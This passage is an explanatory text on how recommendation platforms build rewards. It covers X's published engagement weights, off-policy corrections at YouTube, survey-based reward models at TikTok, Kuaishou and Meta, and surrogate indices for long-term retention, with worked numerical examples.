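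Contributors also choose which videos to compare, and most of those videos are high quality. So Tournesol places unrated videos in the bottom 15 percent of its scores by default. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues acknowledged that their email checks excluded most potential contributors. They have since let contributors vouch for one another, but contributors are still volunteers and may not represent YouTube's viewers.

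Tournesol mainly does two of Hoang's five jobs, collecting data and scoring desirability. It has no model of the world, so contributors have to work out for themselves whether hibiscus tea lowers blood pressure, and many of them will not know. Hoang and colleagues' list of remaining work includes giving more weight to expertise, learning volitions and measuring Tournesol's own impact. They also hope to use the data to align language models. For now, the scores rank videos directly. No recommender is trained with them as a reward, so Tournesol has not tested Hoang's proposals for preventing a policy from corrupting its own reward.

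## How is users' behaviour turned into a reward?

Tournesol needs volunteers to compare videos, but a large platform can record what each user does next without asking anybody a question. Most platforms turn such records into a score with a value formula, the weighted sum of predicted actions:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i).$$

The predictions are based mostly on past engagement. The best predictors are usually how often this user has engaged with similar posts and how often other people have engaged with this one.

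### The weights Twitter published in 2023

When Twitter released part of its code in 2023, it also published a set of ten weights. *Understanding the X Algorithm*, a guide from Tweet Hunter, which sells tools to people who post on X, lists them all.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 |
| Opening the author's profile and liking or replying to a post | 12 |
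| Opening the conversation and liking or replying to a post | 11 |
| Opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes | 10 |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Negative feedback ("show less often", mute or block) | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the same values for the last two. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, the ranking code set every weight to zero by default, and the values came from a separate machine-learning repository. These values therefore document only one configuration.

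Accounts from that year disagree about the ratios. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like and 13.5 times as much as a retweet, but *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, equated a reply with 27 retweets. Social Media Today repeated a list that multiplied likes by 30, retweets by 20 and replies by 1, which nearly reverses the order. The numbers in that list apparently came from the code that searches for candidate posts, not from the formula that ranks them.

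Suppose Twitter had two posts for Ana. Post A is a photograph of a restored bicycle, which she has a 10 percent chance of liking and a 0.2 percent chance of replying to. Post B says that helmets should be compulsory, and she has a 2 percent chance of liking it and a 2 percent chance of replying. If the other actions have negligible probabilities, the scores are

$$A = 0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.002 \times 13.5 = 0.077,$$

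$$B = 0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.02 \times 13.5 = 0.28.$$

Post B scores much higher than Post A, although Ana is five times as likely to like Post A. If there is also a one in 2,000 chance that she will report Post B, its score drops by 0.1845 to 0.0955, which is still above Post A's. It would fall below Post A's only if the chance of a report rose to about one in 1,800.

The same weights can produce a training reward once Ana has seen the post. Software replaces each probability with 1 if she took the action and 0 if she didn't. If she likes Post B and replies to it, the reward is 14. If she scrolls past, it is 0, and if she only reports it, it is −369. If the predictions are accurate, the ranking score is the average reward expected from showing her the post. A recommender that ranks by a value formula is therefore choosing the highest expected immediate reward, even if nobody trains it by reinforcement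 learning.

### What X published in 2026

On 10 January 2026, Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish the new recommendation code within a week and again every four weeks. The first release came on 20 January, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. In the notes to the 15 May release, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions. Eleven are signs of interest, such as replying, expanding a photo or following the author, and the other four are marking a post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The notes include the formula and the list of actions that count against a post, but not the weights.

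The weights followed on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, published by the Russian outlet SecurityLab. X still withheld the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X said it did this to keep spammers from learning how to get around those systems, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

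The August weights below come from Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* and from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer went through the repository with the help of AI.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (formerly retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, for all negative feedback | −43 |
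| Mute | as above | −59 |
| Block | as above | −31 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

With the August weights and the same predictions, Post A scores 0.06. Post B scores 0.11 before the risk of a report is included and −0.007 after, so Ana would now see the photograph first. Reducing the value of a reply from 27 likes to ten is enough to reverse the order.

The new formula also rewards attention that involves no deliberate action. In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute praised Twitter for apparently not predicting whether a user would pause over a post, because people often stare at trashy content they would never share. Even then, two of the ten weights were for staying in a conversation and watching a video. By August 2026, each second that X expected somebody to spend looking at a post added 0.004 to the post's score. Ten seconds therefore add 0.04, as much as an 8 percent chance of a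 like.

Many people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calls this a myth, correctly pointing out that the formula doesn't count likes or reports and uses only the probability that a particular viewer will take each action. But if the predictions are accurate, the ratio still describes a tradeoff that X has accepted. Leaving other actions aside, a post's likes offset its reports when it draws 468 likes for every report.

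X adjusts the weighted sum to get the final score. Its model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so separate code has to prevent repetition. An author's second post keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third keeps 43.75 percent, down to a minimum of 25 percent. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 percent. Engineers chose these numbers by hand, although X says it has removed most such rules.

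X has kept changing the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from after 24 November based on his own AI-assisted reading of the code, Mick reports a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". He presents the new "not interested" weight as a heavier penalty. It is heavier in absolute terms, but relative to a like it fell from about 86 times the weight in August to 79 times. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X's description, predicted replies to such a post do not count towards its score, but the public code is missing one switch, so he could not confirm that the rule was active.

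### How companies choose the weights

One approach is to ask how well each action predicts something the company cares about more, such as retention. Suppose engineers have two predicted signals, likes and long watches, and rescale both so that they vary by the same amount. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ (rho) are their correlations with retention, and $\gamma$ is their correlation with each other (here not a discount factor), the best linear prediction of retention gives them weights proportional to

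$$w_1 = \frac{\rho_1 - \gamma\rho_2}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\rho_2 - \gamma\rho_1}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Suppose likes have a correlation of 0.2 with retention, long watches have a correlation of 0.3 with it, and the two signals have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The weights are then about 0.03 for likes and 0.28 for long watches. Likes get a ninth of the weight of long watches, even though their correlation with retention is two thirds as high, because long watches already provide most of the information about retention that likes provide.

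To use these weights on ordinary probabilities, the engineers must undo the rescaling, which makes the weights of rare actions much larger. If the predicted probability of a like typically varies by 5 percentage points between posts and the predicted probability of a report by 0.01 points, a report needs 500 times the weight to affect the ranking as much. Comments in X's code give a similar reason for its large coefficients. A weight of −234 therefore does not necessarily mean that X considers a report 468 times as informative as a like.

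A correlation between replying and returning doesn't show that replying makes people return. People who reply often may return every day because their friends are on the service, and in that case showing everybody else more argumentative posts wouldn't give them the same reason to return. Companies therefore run A/B tests of different weights. But ten weights with two possible values each make 1,024 combinations, so engineers can test only a few of them. The tests also miss part of the effect, because a like from a user in one group may encourage an author in the other. For this reason, platforms sometimes accept slightly lower retention in a test in return for more likes and comments.

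X seems to have tuned its weight for "not interested" this way. According to Mick, the weight went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, then to −53.07 and −55.72. The first two steps are increases of exactly 10 percent, and the last is 5 percent to within rounding. Software fitting the weight to data would be unlikely to change it by such round amounts, so somebody was probably strengthening it a little at a time, perhaps after checking the results of each step.

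Managers also change weights to correct something they dislike in the feed. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, blamed the reply predictor for showing people ragebait, posts written to make them angry. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he says that X gave the predictor a "15x boost" on friends' posts and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. He gives no data for this. The published code shows a smaller change. It adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 on original posts by people who follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large.

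Some weights can't be set by a retention test. Platforms often penalise nudity, abuse and other sensitive material, even though doing so frequently lowers retention in their experiments. They do this partly on principle and partly because such material worries advertisers and regulators. An experiment can measure how many users a platform loses by applying a penalty, but somebody still has to decide whether the loss is acceptable.

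### The case for ranking by engagement

If engagement signals are crude evidence of what people want, a company could stop predicting them and show posts from followed accounts, newest first. Platforms have tested this repeatedly, and users with chronological feeds consistently spend less time on the service and return less often. In 2020, Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. Over that period, they spent an average of about 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. In a 2018 Facebook test that removed most of the ranking, time spent was 3 percent lower after ten days and still seemed to be falling.

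Neither set of results included the effect on retention. In experiments of this kind, engagement ranking typically increases a service's daily users by between 1 and 9 percent in the long run. For a company with a billion daily users, even 1 percent is ten million people.

The best argument for the value formula is that companies want people to return, but retention is slow and noisy to measure, while a weighted sum of clicks and replies is available immediately and does better than no ranking. Netflix has used the same reasoning. Its engineers found that changes that increased viewing time also tended to increase retention, so they compared versions of the recommender by both viewing time and cancellations.

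However, the experiments compare engagement ranking with a chronological feed, which is a weak alternative because it puts a friend's wedding below forty posts from a news account that published later. Beating it doesn't show that a company has found the right signals. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Facebook found that it could usually increase retention by demoting headlines that exaggerate or withhold information, even though people click on them. So engagement in general seems to help retention, but some kinds of engagement can hurt it. Some companies now also add predicted survey answers to the formula.

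Retention is also the company's objective, not necessarily Ana's, and engagement-ranked feeds have well-documented harms that daily user counts don't register.

### Why the logs mislead

The model behind a value formula learns its probabilities from logs, and users can react only to what the service showed them. If the service has shown Ana ninety crash compilations and two touring documentaries, she may well have given more likes to compilations, even if she prefers documentaries. A system that learns from her total likes will show her even more compilations, making the next logs more one-sided. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2021) calls this a data bias.

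In 2019, Chen and colleagues at YouTube published a correction for a recommender trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of the problem the correction addresses. There are ten items, and each earns a reward equal to its number, from 1 to 10. The old policy favours the worst items. In every 55 displays, it shows item 1 ten times, item 2 nine times, and so on down to item 10, which it shows once.

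Item 1 then has a total reward of 10 × 1 = 10, and item 10 has the same total, 1 × 10 = 10. Items 5 and 6 have the highest totals, at 30 each. Without a correction, the new policy learns to show items in proportion to these totals. It shows the best item about 4.5 percent of the time, as often as the worst, and its average reward is 5.5, the same as choosing at random.

The correction is the kind of reweighting whose weakness Aouali and colleagues illustrated. It multiplies each logged reward by

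$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ (pi) is the new policy's probability of showing item $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ (beta) is the old policy's. Suppose the new policy starts by showing every item 10 percent of the time. The old policy showed item 10 in one display out of 55, so its weight is 0.1 ÷ (1/55) = 5.5. Item 1 gets a weight of 0.1 ÷ (10/55) = 0.55. The corrected totals are 55 for item 10 and 5.5 for item 1, which restores the true ratio of ten to one. In the simulation, the corrected policy learned to choose item 10.

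A real service may not know $\beta$ exactly, so Chen and colleagues trained a second model to estimate it from the logs. If that model overestimates how often the old policy showed a video, the correction will be too small.

### Correcting whole lists and whole visits

YouTube shows several recommendations at once, which requires another change. In a second simulation, one item has a reward of 10, another has 9, and the rest have 1. The standard correction leads the policy to choose the first item nearly every time, but a viewer with two slots to fill should get both good ones. If the policy fills $K$ slots by drawing independently, an item appears at least once with probability

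$$1 - (1 - \pi)^K.$$

When a list has two slots, an item that the policy draws 90 percent of the time appears in 99 percent of lists, so drawing it more often gains almost nothing. Chen and colleagues' *top-K correction* trains the policy on the probability that an item appears in the list. With this correction, the policy in the simulation split its choices roughly 60 to 40 between the two good items.

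They also ran live A/B tests. Adding the standard correction changed the recommendations considerably, and one measure of them changed by a factor of about three. Each improved version served as the control for the next, so adding the gains together does not give the total benefit.

These corrections treat one recommendation at a time, but an early recommendation can affect the rest of a visit. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the method by multiplying the ratios for successive choices. The product can become extreme. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the logged visit gets a weight of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ and counts about a thousand times as much as an ordinary one. With weights this large, the single accidental clicks that Aouali and colleagues described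 would do even more damage.

Reweighting also can't help with an item that the old policy never showed, because the log contains no reactions to it. The service has to show some of these items to learn how people react. In X's August release, the feed could lift one post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people had seen it. By Mick's later reading, authors with up to 50,000 followers were eligible, but X tried their posts only on people who read the language. Such a post may displace one that the viewer would have preferred, but the next version of the model can learn from the viewer's reaction.

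## How can a few survey answers score billions of recommendations?

Jonathan Stray, who studies recommenders at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that one remedy for the ambiguity of clicks and watch time is to ask people what they thought. Zhang and Chen (2016), in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, wrote that Facebook was already surveying tens of thousands of people a day, who rated single stories from one to five stars by how much they had wanted to see them.

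Tens of thousands of survey answers cover almost none of the items a large service shows. To score the rest, a service can use a *survey model*, which is a reward model trained on users' answers to survey questions about single items. It predicts how a person would answer about an item if asked. Stray points out that services predict clicks with the same technology.

### From one answer to a score for every video

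The service first shows a question after a small, randomly chosen share of views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, reports that their platform shows a questionnaire on about 0.5 percent of views and that people click on fewer than 2 percent of the questionnaires. Fewer than one view in 10,000 therefore produces an answer. At these rates, a service making five billion recommendations a day could still collect nearly 500,000 answers daily, but Ana, who sees a hundred videos a day, would answer less than once in a hundred days. The model has to base most of its predictions about her on her behaviour and other people's answers.

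The timing of a survey question affects whose opinions the service collects. Kuaishou shows its question only after somebody has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so people who skip a video immediately are never asked about it.

To correct for differences between the people who answer and those who don't, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, use *nonresponse weighting* at TikTok. They train a second model to predict how likely each person is to answer, using clues such as how many surveys the person has answered before, and then give each answer

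$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question shown})}.$$

Suppose 500 frequent users and 500 occasional users see a question. Only 20 percent of the frequent users answer, and 80 of those 100 liked their video. Only 2 percent of the occasional users answer, and 4 of those 10 liked theirs. Overall, 84 of the 110 answers, or 76 percent, are favourable. Weighting counts each frequent user's answer 5 times and each occasional user's answer 50 times, which gives (80 × 5 + 4 × 50) ÷ 1,000, or 60 percent.

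The corrected figure depends heavily on ten people. If one of them had answered differently, the figure would have moved by five percentage points. It also relies on the assumption that the occasional users who answered resemble those who didn't.

With these weights, TikTok's model became better at picking out disliked videos. Given one video that was disliked and one that wasn't, the model picked out the disliked one 74 percent of the time without the weights and 77 percent with them. Among the quarter of people least likely to answer, the figure rose from 71 to 85.5 percent. But Yu and colleagues could check the predictions only against the answers they had, so the test doesn't cover people who never respond. They also acknowledge that some people may answer at random.

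Once engineers have trained the survey model on the weighted answers, it can estimate the probability of a particular answer for any person and any video. The service then adds the estimates to the ranking score as extra terms in the value formula. TikTok's version is

$$\text{final score} = \text{other scores} + \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{survey answer}_i).$$

Ana's video service gave the crash compilation a score of 8.5 and the second repair film 7.0. Suppose its survey model predicts a 30 percent chance that she would answer "I don't like it" about the compilation, and a 5 percent chance for the repair film. If that answer has a weight of −10, the scores become 5.5 and 6.5, and the repair film comes first without Ana having answered a survey. After TikTok launched its model, reports fell by 1.75 percent and dislikes by 2.57 percent.

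Kuaishou trains its ranking model directly on the survey answers instead of adding a separate prediction. The answers are so few that behavioural data would outweigh them, so Li and colleagues reserve a small set of the model's parameters for the answers alone. A further training step shifts the main ranking towards videos that people called satisfying. In a seven-day A/B test on 5.1 percent of traffic, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9 percent in one setting and 0.5 percent in another, and a seven-day retention measure rose by about 0.04 percent in both.

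### Meta's model of people's interests

In January 2026, Meta described a survey model for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta collects thousands of answers a day, weights them to correct for sampling and nonresponse, and reduces each one to a yes or no. It calls the resulting model User True Interest Survey (UTIS).

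Meta compared UTIS with its earlier rule of thumb for guessing people's interests. When the old rule identified a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3 percent of the time. UTIS raised this figure, called *precision*, to 63.2 percent. It also raised *recall*, the share of matching videos the system finds, from 45.4 to 66.1 percent, and *accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are correct, from 59.5 to 71.5 percent.

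Together, these figures imply that about 39 percent of the videos matched their viewers' interests. For 1,000 videos, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Old rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Matching videos found | 178 | 260 |
| Matching videos missed | 215 | 133 |
| Other videos wrongly called a match | 191 | 151 |
| Other videos correctly rejected | 416 | 456 |

A rule that rejected every video would have been right about 61 percent of the time, so the old rule's accuracy was easy to beat. UTIS is about eleven percentage points more accurate than rejecting every video, but more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not matches.

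Meta then ran A/B tests with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, so if 39 percent of ratings had been high before, about 41 percent would be high afterward. Low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, total engagement rose by 5.2 percent, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34 percent. The ratings are good evidence that UTIS does what Meta trained it to do, since people who got the new ranking were more likely to say that videos matched their interests. Meta also claims better retention but gives no figure, and its announcement leaves out the length of the tests and the margins of error.

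### Asking people whether they will return

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another group at Meta, instead asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". *Retentive Relevance*, their paper for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media, describes the survey. The question could follow any video, including one the person had skipped. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they also collected 58,872 answers about whether a video matched people's interests and 76,263 about whether it was worth their time.

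They first tested whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day. A model given each person's activity from the past 28 days and the same day, along with other details, was accurate 78 percent of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83 percent. For people with little recorded activity, accuracy rose from 73 to 76 percent. Neither of the other questions made a significant difference.

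To apply the question to everyone, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a logistic model,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}},$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that a person would give a favourable answer about a video, $x$ is a list of features of the person and the video, $w$ holds a learned weight for each feature, and $b$ is a constant. This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, with a weighted sum in place of the difference between two scores. "Likely" and "very likely" counted as favourable. The researchers left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the model worse at separating favourable answers from unfavourable ones.

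The prediction changes a video's ranking score only if it is fairly high or fairly low:

$$\text{final score} = \text{base score} + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } p > 0.76 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.38 \le p \le 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - p) & \text{if } p < 0.38. \end{cases}$$

Bakhshi and colleagues don't give the values of $\alpha$ (alpha) and $\beta$ (beta), so suppose they are 0.2 and 0.5, and that the touring documentary has a base score of 5.0 for Ana. If the model predicts an 80 percent chance of a favourable answer, the score rises to 5.2. At 60 percent it stays at 5.0. At 30 percent it falls by 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, to 4.96, and at 10 percent it falls by 0.14, to 4.86.

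The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80 percent of boosts would be correct, and the lower threshold so that 60 percent of demotions would be correct. About two in five demotions are therefore mistakes, but the sliding penalty limits the damage because a video just below the lower threshold gets almost no penalty.

In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030 (±0.026) and reported content fell by 1.36 (±0.11). The results table labels these changes as percent in one place and as percentage points in another. Percent is more likely, since sessions per user is a count. If so, people who would have opened the app 10,000 times opened it about 10,003 times, and the margin of error ranges from less than one extra visit to nearly six. The effect on complaints was much larger. Taps on "not interested" also fell, by 2.6 percent.

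Ana may intend to return, and may actually return, without benefiting from it. A smoker can truthfully say that he is very likely to buy another packet. The drop in complaints suggests that people saw fewer videos they disliked at the time, but it would not show whether they had formed a habit they later regret.

### Proxies built from proxies

Both Meta models use predictions of likes, shares and other actions as inputs, so they can learn a preference only if it is reflected in behaviour or in the other features. Suppose Ana watches crash compilations and repair films for equally long and likes both equally often, but would say that only the repair films match her interests. A model that had only her predicted actions would give both the same survey score. Meta adds features describing the videos and the users, which might help the model score them differently if similar people also say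 that only the repair films match their interests.

This weakens one of Bakhshi and colleagues' arguments. They found that people's answers about returning shared little information with their recorded behaviour, and concluded that the survey adds something new. But that also makes the answers harder to predict from behaviour. The improvement from 78 to 83 percent came from people's actual answers. The ranking system has only estimates of those answers, and the estimates probably predict return less well.

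Meta also uses UTIS's predicted survey answers to train some of the models that search for candidate videos. UTIS computes those answers partly from predicted behaviour, so an error in the behaviour predictions can pass into UTIS's predictions and then into the models that learn to imitate them.

The surveys may also have only a small influence on the final ranking. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists ten significant predictions behind the feed, all about actions such as liking a reel, hiding it or watching it to the end. The list is not exhaustive, but it fits Meta's description of the UTIS boost as modest.

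### Why interest may not predict return but still increase it

The results of the two Meta studies seem to conflict on the value of asking people about their interests. In Bakhshi and colleagues' test, these answers raised the accuracy of next-day predictions from 78.0 to 78.2 percent, which was not a significant change. But Meta reports that ranking by predicted interest improved retention.

Both results can be correct, partly because one video rarely determines whether someone returns the next day. If half of the 58,872 answers were favourable and about half of the people returned, a simple comparison could reliably detect only return-rate differences of about 0.8 percentage points or more. An A/B test with 10 million users, split evenly, could detect a difference of about 0.06 points. The new ranking also affects every video those users see, so many small effects can add up.

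Bakhshi and colleagues' prediction model also had data on how people behaved. If Ana liked a video and watched all of it, her answer that it matched her interests adds little to a prediction of whether she will return. The same answer can still improve a ranking system by helping to set how much each predicted action should count. Better weights could increase retention even if the answers added no information beyond the behaviour data.

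The studies may not have measured the same outcome either. Bakhshi and colleagues counted people as returning if they watched more than a minimal number of videos the next day, while Meta's announcement doesn't specify its retention measure. The gain Meta reports may also be very small.

### What several platforms report

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about single items. One reported that the correlation between predicted and actual answers is typically around 0.2, though sometimes higher.

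A correlation of 0.2 means that the predictions account for only 4 percent of the variation in answers, since 0.2² = 0.04. That is far too little to know what Ana thinks of a particular video, but choosing videos with high predictions can still raise the average answer. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, answers for the tenth of videos with the highest predictions will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, or about a third of a star if the standard deviation is one star. Several platforms also said that the same model could work better for some subjects than others, giving cats and politics as an example, so engineers may need to collect extra answers where it does badly.

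The wording of the question also changes the reward. Participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and considered "worth your time" a low bar. YouTube once responded by making most of the answer options superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can also try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify demoting content it wants to demote for a more controversial reason. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

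Survey predictions can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. The effect on retention is less certain. Multiple platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention but others did not. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. The later tests by Bakhshi and colleagues and by Li and colleagues give some figures, but all are below a tenth of a percent, cover only one or two weeks, and come from companies testing their own products.

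There is even less evidence that ranking changes make people better off. Workshop participants agreed that most changes affect overall satisfaction with a platform too little to be detected reliably. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change that favoured "meaningful social interactions", and found no difference in general well-being between those who had it and a group that had gone without it for six months. Ranking may still affect well-being, since a new ranking can also change what publishers produce for both groups.

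## How can an outcome weeks away become a reward today?

A survey can record only what Ana thinks of a video at the time. The company mostly wants to know whether she will still be using the service in two months, and Ana might want to know whether the service has been good for her. By the time either answer is known, the service will have chosen thousands more videos for her.

Waiting for the outcome is rarely practical. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a member who plays a few minutes of a show on the first day and takes several weeks to finish it. If Netflix waited until then to train on this data, its recommender would be out of date and particularly bad at recommending new titles.

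Late outcomes also vary for many reasons unrelated to any one recommendation. Ana may cancel because she has lost her job or finished the only series she joined for. If 80 percent of users are still active after 60 days, and one good recommendation raises that by a hundredth of a percentage point, an experiment with the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the effect needs about

$$n = \frac{16 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.0001^2} = 256 \text{ million}$$

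people in each group.

Even when the outcome is good, it is hard to tell which recommendation deserves the credit. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) gives the example of a Spotify listener who discovers a podcast on the search page, sees it recommended again on later days, and is still listening two months later. The first recommendation may have been valuable only because later ones reminded her of the show. Separate teams also run the search page, the home page and the playlists, and each optimises immediate results on its own page. Leike and colleagues described the same credit assignment problem in Go, but here it spans two months and several teams.

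### The surrogate index

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A cancer trial may take years to show whether a drug prolongs life, so they often measure tumour size instead. An early measurement used this way is called a *surrogate*. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction of the later outcome.

The method uses two sets of data. Old records contain people's early measurements and their late outcomes, but not the new policy. A new experiment shows who got the new policy and what their early measurements were, but the late outcomes have not happened yet. Let $S$ be a person's early measurements, $X$ what the service knew about the person beforehand, and $Y$ the late outcome. The surrogate index is the average late outcome in the old records among people with the same measurements and background:

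$$\mu(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\; X = x\,].$$

Software computes $\mu$ for everyone in the new experiment. If the experiment assigned people at random, the predicted effect is

$$E[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{new policy}] - E[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{old policy}].$$

When the relationship is a straight line, this amounts to multiplying two numbers. Suppose that in a video service's old records, 70 percent of the people who completed a series were active 60 days later, compared with 30 percent of those who didn't, a difference of 0.4. If a new policy raises the share of people who complete a series from 20 to 25 percent, the predicted gain in 60-day return is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 20,000 more people per million users. The engineers can make this prediction as soon as they know who completed a series.

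The prediction is correct under three conditions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The experiment assigns the new policy at random, or in a way that is as good as random once we account for $X$.
- **Surrogacy.** Among people with the same $S$ and $X$, those who got the new policy have the same late outcomes as those who didn't. This normally requires that the policy affects the outcome only through the early measurements, and that nothing unrecorded influences both the measurements and the outcome.
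- **Comparability.** People with the same $S$ and $X$ have the same late outcomes in the experiment as in the old records.

An A/B test satisfies the first condition by design. Surrogacy is the hardest to defend. Athey and colleagues prove that the three conditions together have no testable implications when the late outcome is missing from the experiment, so testing them requires at least one experiment that runs long enough to observe that outcome.

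The same index can serve as a reward. After each of Ana's visits, software can enter her early measurements into $\mu$ and use the result to train the policy. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies this idea to price discounts for subscribers. In that setting, surrogacy means that a discount affects later retention and revenue only through things the company can observe early, such as how much subscribers read and what they pay at first.

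### When autoplay completes the series

Now suppose the new policy gets its additional completions by playing the next episode automatically. Ana falls asleep during episode six, and the service plays the last two while she sleeps. It records that she completed the series, but she has no more reason to come back than before.

If all the additional completions are like this, the true gain is zero instead of 0.02. The 20 percent who would have completed a series anyway still return 70 percent of the time, but the additional 5 percent return only 30 percent of the time, so the rate among all completers falls to 62 percent. Two people with the same early measurement now have different chances of returning depending on which policy they got, which violates surrogacy.

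Autoplay may also drive people away. Some will resent losing their place in the series or staying up too late. If this lowers 60-day return by one percentage point overall, the true effect is −0.01, but the index still predicts +0.02 because it is calculated only from completions. Statisticians call this reversal the *surrogate paradox*. A policy rewarded for completions would learn to use autoplay more.

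Athey and colleagues make a similar point about advertisements. If the old records come from informative advertisements, clicks predict purchases because people who clicked were often interested in the product, but a clickbait advertisement attracts clicks without that interest. They recommend adding more measurements, such as time spent on the seller's website, to reduce the error. The video service could likewise record whether Ana touched the remote during the last two episodes. That would show whether the episodes played to an empty sofa, but not whether she resented being up until two.

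### The effect of free time

Even without autoplay, the 0.4 may be wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) points out that people with more free time watch more and are more likely to keep a streaming subscription. The following invented records of 3,000 people show how much this can matter.

| | Completed a series | Did not complete one |
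|---|---|---|
| Plenty of free time (80% return) | 500 | 400 |
| Little free time (20% return) | 100 | 2,000 |
| Overall return rate | 70% | 30% |

Within each row, completing a series makes no difference to whether people return. The whole gap of 0.4 exists because most of the completers had plenty of free time. A policy that persuaded more people to complete a series would not change how much free time they had, so it would not change their return rate. If the service knew people's free time, it could remove the error by including free time in $X$, but it can only guess at free time from their behaviour.

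Bibaut and colleagues also describe how the surrogate paradox can arise without a trick like autoplay. Suppose 90 percent of users are loyal and would stay whatever happened, and a new policy gets them to watch an hour more each week. The other 10 percent, who are close to leaving, watch half an hour less, and their return rate falls by five percentage points. Average viewing then rises by 51 minutes a week, but the overall return rate falls by half a percentage point.

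Companies that have run many A/B tests can use those tests, instead of ordinary records, to estimate how early outcomes relate to later ones. Netflix does this in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025).

### How well early predictions have worked

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California, using nine years of employment data from four places. They set aside the long-term outcomes for one place, Riverside, and predicted them from early results there and the records of the other three. Six quarters of data were enough to get close to the programme's true long-term effects. The estimates of its effect on employment had standard errors 35 percent smaller than estimates made from the full nine years of outcomes, because the predicted outcomes leave out changes in people's later lives that their early results don't predict.

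The largest test on a recommender comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of each A/B test to predict a metric averaged over 63 days. Across 1,098 versions of the recommender, the prediction led to the same statistical conclusion as the full measurement about 95 percent of the time.

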